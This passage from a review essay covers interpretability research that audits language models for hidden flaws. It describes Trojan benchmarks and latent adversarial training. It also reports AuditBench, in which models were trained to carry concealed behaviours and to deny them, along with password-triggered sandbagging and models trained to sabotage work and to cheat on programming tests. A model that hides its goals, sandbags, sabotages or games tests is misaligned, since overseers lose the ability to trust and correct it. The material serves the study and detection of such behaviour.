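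After the competition, people had identified every patch and natural-feature trigger with at least one method, but they had still not identified the style triggers. Casper and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tools failed to capture the styles or people couldn't recognise a style from the results.

### Is a deceptive model like a Trojaned one?

In *EIS VIII*, Casper argues that this work bears on deceptive alignment. The post uses Paul Christiano's example of an AI system that behaves well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of a very large number. Developers can't show it the solution during training because they don't have it. Casper says the important properties for a debugger are that the trigger is hard to find during development and that the system probably has a good deal of internal circuitry for the bad behaviour. Trojans have both properties,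 so methods for detecting and removing them might also work against deceptive alignment.

Casper acknowledges that people usually plant Trojans by tampering with data, and deception wouldn't arise that way. Charlie Steiner, a reader, pointed out further differences:

- The tools in the Trojan benchmark are told which class the trigger produces. There is no equivalent for deception unless someone already knows what the deceptive behaviour looks like.
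- Some Trojan detectors look for unusual statistics in a network's features. Deception is supposed to come from the system's normal reasoning, so it may leave no such mark.
- A Trojaned network misbehaves as soon as it sees the trigger. A deceptive system might gather power gradually, with no sudden change to detect.

Casper agreed with most of this and added the last point to the post. Casper replied to the first point that knowing what deception looks like is a separate problem from finding what triggers it. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but it means a good benchmark score covers only one of the two problems.

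Casper's preferred remedy is latent adversarial training, which doesn't require anyone to find the trigger or understand the circuitry. Ordinary adversarial training alters the input. Latent adversarial training alters the activations inside the network, which Casper compares to giving the model "synthetic hallucinations". If $h(x)$ is the latent representation of an input $x$ at some layer, and $g$ is the rest of the network, the objective is roughly

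$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(h(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

An inner search looks for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes the network behave worst, as measured by the error $L$ against the desired output $y$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that it behaves well despite the change. Nobody can give Christiano's system the factors of the number, but a change to its activations might make it act as if it had seen them. This works only if the inner search reaches the relevant state and $L$ is high for the resulting behaviour, so Steiner's first objection applies again.

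### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have since extended the idea from image triggers to the goals and habits of chatbots. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective. A team can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

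In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in most conversations. Others are narrow. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

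Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so they also trained each model not to, using one of two methods. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, and the stronger one also penalized confessions. This gave 56 models. They report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger version.

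The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, 12 of which added one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools were black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues a raw document instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words are supplied. These tools were no better than chat when offered directly. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

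White-box tools, which read or change activations, did worse. Their effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | 34.4% against 33.5% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

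Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where they showed features related to AI governance and so raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. With each of two black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. The autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

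Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. The gap supports the survey's argument for testing whether a tool helps its user, not just whether its output looks informative. It also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because the same black-box techniques scored about 35% or more than 50% depending on how much work went into packaging them. Better packaging might help white-box tools too.

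The UK's AI Security Institute got a different result when it tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Probes and sparse autoencoders helped, but the institute found them fragile and easily confused.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer white-box tool, and they address the problem that features are hard to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $h$ into a written description $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, has to recover the vector from the description alone. They train both to reduce the error

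$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

A description that captures more of the activation allows a better reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6–0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or true. Training the verbalizer on summaries first, and penalizing it for drifting from ordinary language, keeps the text readable. The verbalizer still makes things up. For example, a description may name a particular king when the original text mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check important conclusions by other means. In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the change back into activations, and got the model to change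 its rhyme about half the time.

They then gave the tool to agents investigating the model from Marks's exercise. These agents found the root cause of its misbehaviour more effectively than agents with baseline tools, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused it. Casper asked for this kind of evidence, in which a tool is compared with competing tools on a realistic task. But it comes from a single model with a planted flaw, and the AuditBench results varied sharply with how the flaws were planted.

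### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a Trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. *EIS VIII* cites work in which several Trojan detectors failed when attackers relabelled natural images instead of inserting a crude patch. In language models, narrow training like that used for AuditBench changes a small part of the model's representations in ways researchers can read fairly easily.

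The AuditBench scores show how much this can matter. Text completion found the planted behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. These models had learned the behaviour from documents, so asking them to write documents brought it out well. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested only on the first group would have badly overestimated text completion.

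Real deception may, however, be easier to catch than the planted kind. The AI Security Institute's sandbagging models simply performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. A genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and the institute suggests that this reasoning could make it easier to detect.

A planted flaw can also be hard to see if the model has other problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but left it out when summarising about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed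 unrelated misbehaviour.

On balance, success on planted flaws is weak evidence that a tool will find natural ones, and failure is stronger evidence that it won't. Casper and colleagues doubt that failure is strong evidence against a tool's value. Their doubt is fair for tools with other purposes, but if a tool can't help anyone find a strong, simple flaw, there is little reason to rely on it to find a subtle one.

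A few results concern flaws that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to look for real objects that confuse an image classifier when pasted into a picture. Without human involvement, it found working versions of all nine such attacks that they knew of from earlier research. It also found new ones. For example, pasting in a cat makes the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and pasting in a young child makes it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. SNAFUE did much worse when the two classes had little in common. Of 1,000 pasted images meant to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one worked on at least half of the pictures.

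Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Their tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. That led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The tool helped explain a flaw that Anthropic's staff already knew about.

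## Casper's case against mechanistic interpretability and how it has held up

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to recover the algorithm that a network has learned. This is a more ambitious goal than finding a planted trigger, which someone can do without knowing how the network works. By early 2023, mechanistic interpretability had become a favourite approach among people worried about AI safety. In parts V and VI of the sequence, Casper argued that it was not on course to produce tools that engineers would use.

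### Four criticisms

Casper's complaint about hand-picked results applies to much of interpretability, but it is stronger for circuits because a large network contains so many subnetworks that anyone looking for neurons that seem to work together will find some by chance. Casper objected that Chris Olah and colleagues, in an influential 2020 article on circuits, presented selected examples without correcting for this.

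Casper also argued that the tasks were too easy. Researchers had explained how networks detect curves, do modular arithmetic or work out which name should end a sentence. Few researchers explained why they chose their task, so Casper suspected that some had chosen tasks that gave clean results. A person can easily guess how a network might solve a task with a trivial solution. But developers train neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program to solve by hand, and Casper expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to have complicated causes.

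Casper also shared the survey's objection that circuits require too much expert labour. After about six years of this research, Casper could not point to any tool from it that beat the alternatives on a problem engineers faced.

Casper thought the studies of curve detection and modular arithmetic left "little room for plausible doubt" about how those networks worked. He also praised the study of name completion, in which ablating the proposed circuit made the model worse at the task, though the circuit didn't account for all of the model's performance. But he complained that the researchers stopped there, when they could have used what they knew to debug a model or implant a backdoor.

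Casper also defended exploratory work, including work on toy models, and objected only that it took up most of the field's effort. On AXRP, he said that the right mix depends partly on timing, and that more people should be building tools that work now if very capable AI systems might arrive soon.

Commenting on Casper's first post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave some reasons why worthwhile research might not have produced useful tools yet. Researchers might have a clear plan that depends on components nobody has built, or only a rough idea that understanding networks must help somehow. Greenblatt wouldn't worry much about the first case, but thought the second was very common and could lead people to misdirect their effort.

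Casper didn't know of a worked-out example of the first case. Neel Nanda suggested Anthropic's research on superposition as one. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. Nanda thought researchers had to understand it before they could make sense of circuits in language models.

Nanda's example held up fairly well. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition, and in May 2024 Anthropic applied them to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. This weakened the objection about toy models, but it did not show that the resulting tools were better than simpler ones.

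### Why hypotheses are the hard part

Casper makes his deeper argument in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. He divides mechanistic interpretability into two steps, generating a hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements and then testing it.

Casper was optimistic about testing hypotheses, largely because of causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. Suppose a hypothesis implies that a neuron registers only whether a picture contains a wheel. The researcher can replace the neuron's activation on one wheel picture with its activation on another. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should hardly change.

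Generating the hypothesis is harder. Casper compares it to program synthesis (automatically writing a program to carry out a specified task), program induction (inferring a program from examples of its inputs and outputs) and programming language translation (rewriting code in another language). Translation is roughly what a researcher does when turning a network's weights into readable code. None of the three scaled well to large problems at the time, and even translation between Python and Java was only partly automatic. Translating weights should be harder still, because they aren't written in a language that people can read.

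Human experts had avoided the problem by choosing tasks for which they could write the program themselves. Casper thought this would do little to help with real networks, just as solving toy program synthesis problems by hand does little to help with real ones. He concluded that safety researchers doing mechanistic work should prioritise automating hypothesis generation. They could start from existing methods for extracting decision trees from networks or distilling networks into short programs, though he admitted these had not scaled well either.

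He also warned against pruning a network and calling what remains the mechanism, a mistake people can also make with weight masking. Researchers had shown in 2020 that they could "train" a network with random weights just by pruning the weights that hurt its performance.

One reader thought the link to program synthesis was possible but "far from obvious", and pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Casper accepted the general point but answered that the toy problems here lacked what makes the real ones hard, and that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive tools.

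Another reader thought full automation was too strict a requirement, and that it would be enough for human labour to grow very slowly with the size of the network, for example with its logarithm. Then going from a million parameters to a billion would increase the labour by half, because the base-10 logarithm rises from 6 to 9. This seems a better target than Casper's, since it keeps human insight where it is useful and still deals with the problem of scale.

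Automation has since progressed, though mostly not in the form Casper had in mind. Natural language autoencoders automatically generate hypotheses about activations, but these are prose descriptions that may be wrong, rather than programs. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) is closer to his proposal. It calls for generating and testing explicit hypotheses, with graphs that show how a model combines concepts, but so far it is only a plan for experiments.

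### Old ideas under new names

Casper also accused safety researchers of renaming existing work. By 2012, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were studying "entanglement", in which a network mixes several features across its neurons, and a large literature on disentanglement followed. Olah and colleagues barely engaged with that literature when they wrote about "polysemantic" neurons and "superposition" in 2020. Casper thought the new terms had split researchers into two groups working on the same problem.

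Casper's most specific example is an activation function that Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022 to make neurons easier to interpret. It makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strong activation suppresses the others. Casper pointed out that this idea, called lateral inhibition, was old, and that AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, had used a version of it.

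Some readers welcomed the criticism, and one suggested that causal scrubbing might duplicate academic work on causal abstraction. Others objected, including one who argued that groups often use different terms for related ideas, that reinvention can help a field, and that Casper needed to show a case where isolation had wasted effort or caused confusion. Casper replied that the different terms had confused him, and that the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for training interpretable networks while the safety community had not.

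The examples show that the safety researchers cited too little, but they are weaker evidence of wasted effort, because two groups can share a concept without doing the same technical work.

### A challenge with hidden rules

Casper then set a test in which the researchers couldn't choose the task. He invented two rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and asked people to recover the rules by studying the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn tried to recover both rules, spending about 24 working hours on each before the final checks.

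The first network was a convolutional network that sorted MNIST images, small pictures of handwritten digits, into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, plotted the activations of a layer of 200 neurons and found that the images formed a V. Feature visualizations suggested that the V's arms corresponded to a particular handwritten 1, which Casper had supplied as a hint, and its photographic negative. Some neurons responded to the 1 and others to the negative. The network put an image in class 1 if it resembled either picture closely enough, and otherwise in class 0.

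Casper's actual rule used the distance between an image $x$ and the hint image $c$, obtained by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance belonged to class 1, and those at a medium distance to class 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn instead measured similarity by multiplying the image by $c - \tfrac12$, pixel by pixel, and adding up the results. The two measures are nearly the same. If $c$ contains only black pixels (0) and $n$ white ones (1), then

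$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = n - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right)$$

so a large distance from the 1 is the same thing as a strong resemblance to its negative.

They used interventions to test the mechanism as well as the rule, and the results confirmed the idea they had taken from feature visualization. Switching off the 31 neurons that detected the negative reduced performance to chance on images that resembled the negative, while switching off the 48 neurons that detected the 1 barely affected performance on those images. In a causal scrubbing test, they swapped activations between images that their hypothesis treated as equivalent, and 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

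The second network was a transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a single layer. It received two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule was deliberately odd. It starts with a score of zero and applies these steps:

1. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
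4. Add 5.5 if $y < 133 - x$ and the score is below −3.
5. Answer 0 if the score is negative, and 1 otherwise.

For $x = 4$ and $y = 9$, the score goes from 3 to 1 to −4 to 1.5, so the answer is 1.

The network learned no such program. In the second part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that it had mostly memorised the pattern of answers in compressed form. It answers 1 roughly when

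$$a_1(x) + b_1(y) > t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_2(x) + b_2(y) > t_2$$

Here $a_1$, $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$ are lists with a value for each possible number, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are thresholds. This description matched the network's answers for 91.5% of pairs. They argued that nobody could realistically recover Casper's rule from the network, because the rule wasn't in it.

Casper called the first solution a clear win in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He accepted the second "with an asterisk" because it explained the network but didn't find the rule. He regretted that the hint for the first challenge had let another person find the rule just by playing with the network.

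Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't count the missing rule as a failure, because they had wanted to know what the model was doing and had largely found out. Casper agreed, but argued that if networks often fill in answers from nearby examples instead of learning programs, researchers shouldn't expect to find neat algorithms inside them. People hoping to learn new science from a network's internals might also be disappointed.

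The result partly weakens and partly supports his argument about program synthesis. A network that hasn't learned a program can be explained without synthesising one, and two rules with four lists mostly explained this network. But a network that had memorised far more would need a far longer description. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often large models learn algorithms, since this network had trained on half of all possible inputs and could do well by interpolating between them.

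Another researcher later offered a second explanation of the transformer. Casper found it compelling too, and noted that the two were fairly different accounts of the same process.

### Ten predictions about sparse autoencoders

On 5 May 2024, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists the predictions. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and Casper scored his predictions the same day.

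| Prediction | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect the inputs that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers steer the model with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Running the model through the autoencoder removes abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
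| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour present in that data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a new bug absent from that data | 5% | No |
| The autoencoder detects unusual inputs by reconstructing them badly | 15% | No |
| Latent adversarial training on the autoencoder's features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

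Casper gave the paper $1 - p$ points for each thing it contained and $-p$ for each thing it lacked, where $p$ is the probability he had assigned to it. The first three predictions added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the other seven subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

The score is the number of things that happened minus the number Casper expected, or 3 − 3.74. If the predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would come true, so the shortfall was unremarkable. It is more telling that the paper did only kinds of work that researchers had done before, and did not show that sparse autoencoders beat other techniques.

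One reader asked whether steering the model didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that the team had chosen edits to suit the features they had found. He wanted them to start from a fixed list of edits and compare the results with other ways of changing a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because a sparse autoencoder must first be trained, which takes a lot of computing power.

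Casper went further and wondered whether "safety washing", the use of safety claims for publicity, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work. He complained that the paper made overly general claims and left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, such as the misleading patterns in BERT. He also pointed to the company's promotion of its results and to a policy memo that treated the "black box" problem as solved.

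A reader answered that the memo came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Anthropic's researchers had openly said much remained to be done. Casper agreed that the researchers had said this, but thought broad claims about interpretable features had contributed to the misconception. Another reader defended the paper for testing whether the method scales, an experiment independent researchers couldn't afford to run. The charge is weak as a claim about motives, since it rests mainly on publicity and on how outsiders used the results. Anthropic's researchers have also since run practical tests of the kind Casper wanted, including the audit of a model with a hidden objective.

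The Manifold market was on whether at least eight of the ten things would happen by 26 May 2025, in a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Its creator presumed that they had not, briefly invited objections, and resolved it NO on 2 June. This adds little to the original result, because YES required five more successes and no remaining item had a probability above 25%.

### Five tiers of evidence

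By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful. In part XIV of the sequence, he sorted interpretability research into five tiers:

1. *Pontification.* Researchers look at results and assert an interpretation.
2. *Basic science.* They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirm it.
3. *Streetlight or toy demonstrations.* They do a useful type of task, but in a toy setting or on a case chosen because it was easy.
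4. *Useful engineering.* They show that the tool does a useful task better than other techniques, or does something the others can't.
5. *Net safety benefit.* They show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps people build more powerful AI.

Casper put several recent results near the top of the third tier. He particularly liked a study in which Samuel Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a small classifier. They knew about the bias in advance, but their method didn't need labels that separated gender from the intended signal, so it resembled a real investigation, where the investigator may not know what to look for. He thought research had barely entered the fourth tier, through a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to expert players.

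Nanda had asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Forecasters put the probability at 63%, which Casper thought was too low. He also made eight new predictions about the next big paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that a good result on any one of them would probably become a paper of its own, so counting successes in the next paper would measure how teams divide their work into papers. Shah suggested predicting what would happen by a given date instead, and Casper conceded that this was a good point.

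### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Google DeepMind's results were less encouraging than Casper's forecast. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the team stopped asking whether it was on track to break a whole model into interpretable parts and began measuring what sparse autoencoders could do. The autoencoders were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations. For concepts chosen in advance, they did worse than linear probes and than steering vectors, which change behaviour by adding a fixed direction to the activations.

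*The Hitchhiker's Guide to* actionable interpretability reports that simple methods also often steer language models better than interpretability methods do, as the 2025 benchmark AxBench showed. The guide also describes MIB, a benchmark from the same year that directly compares mechanistic methods, as Casper had asked.

These results support Casper's demand for baselines more than his pessimism. Sparse autoencoders did best at generating hypotheses, which he had called the hard part of mechanistic interpretability. Most of his ten predictions concerned other uses, such as fine-tuning and editing. However, a surprising feature is a clue about a model and is far from explaining its algorithm. In AuditBench, the investigating agent sometimes failed to use such clues.

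Nanda, Conmy and colleagues set out the new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both, describes the dispute as whether to ground research in measurable safety tasks or to seek a full understanding of networks from the bottom up. It says each side is partly right, and agrees with the pragmatists that progress has to be checked against real behaviour and data.

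Casper's standard is close to the pragmatic one, but there is a good objection to applying it everywhere. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* argues that ordinary machine learning is already well suited to problems that people can define by a network's inputs and outputs, so interpretability should take on problems that can't be defined that way. On this view, a probe used only as a classifier isn't practical interpretability, because nobody uses it to understand anything. If so, a benchmark with known answers may favour simple methods partly because its designers have to specify the answers in advance. An interpretability tool then doesn't need to win on such tasks, but its supporters still need to show that it can solve problems that can't be defined by inputs and outputs.

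Casper added part XV, *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*, on 17 March 2025. In a comment under that post, he estimated that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge in the case he was discussing. He assumed that in practice developers would then fix it with more adversarial fine-tuning. This is a more modest role for interpretability than in the 2024 predictions, where researchers were to use the same tool to find and fix a flaw.

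Casper had meanwhile begun to worry about what success would bring. In part XIV he expected mechanistic tools to favour defenders, because removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that the leading AI companies would use the tools only for safety, and wondered whether he should have written less about the field's failures and more about this risk. Six days after part XV, he published an essay that presented AI safety as a problem for institutions. In the discussion that followed, he said that developers were probably already good enough at alignment, and that further progress on it could speed up AI development and make misuse worse.
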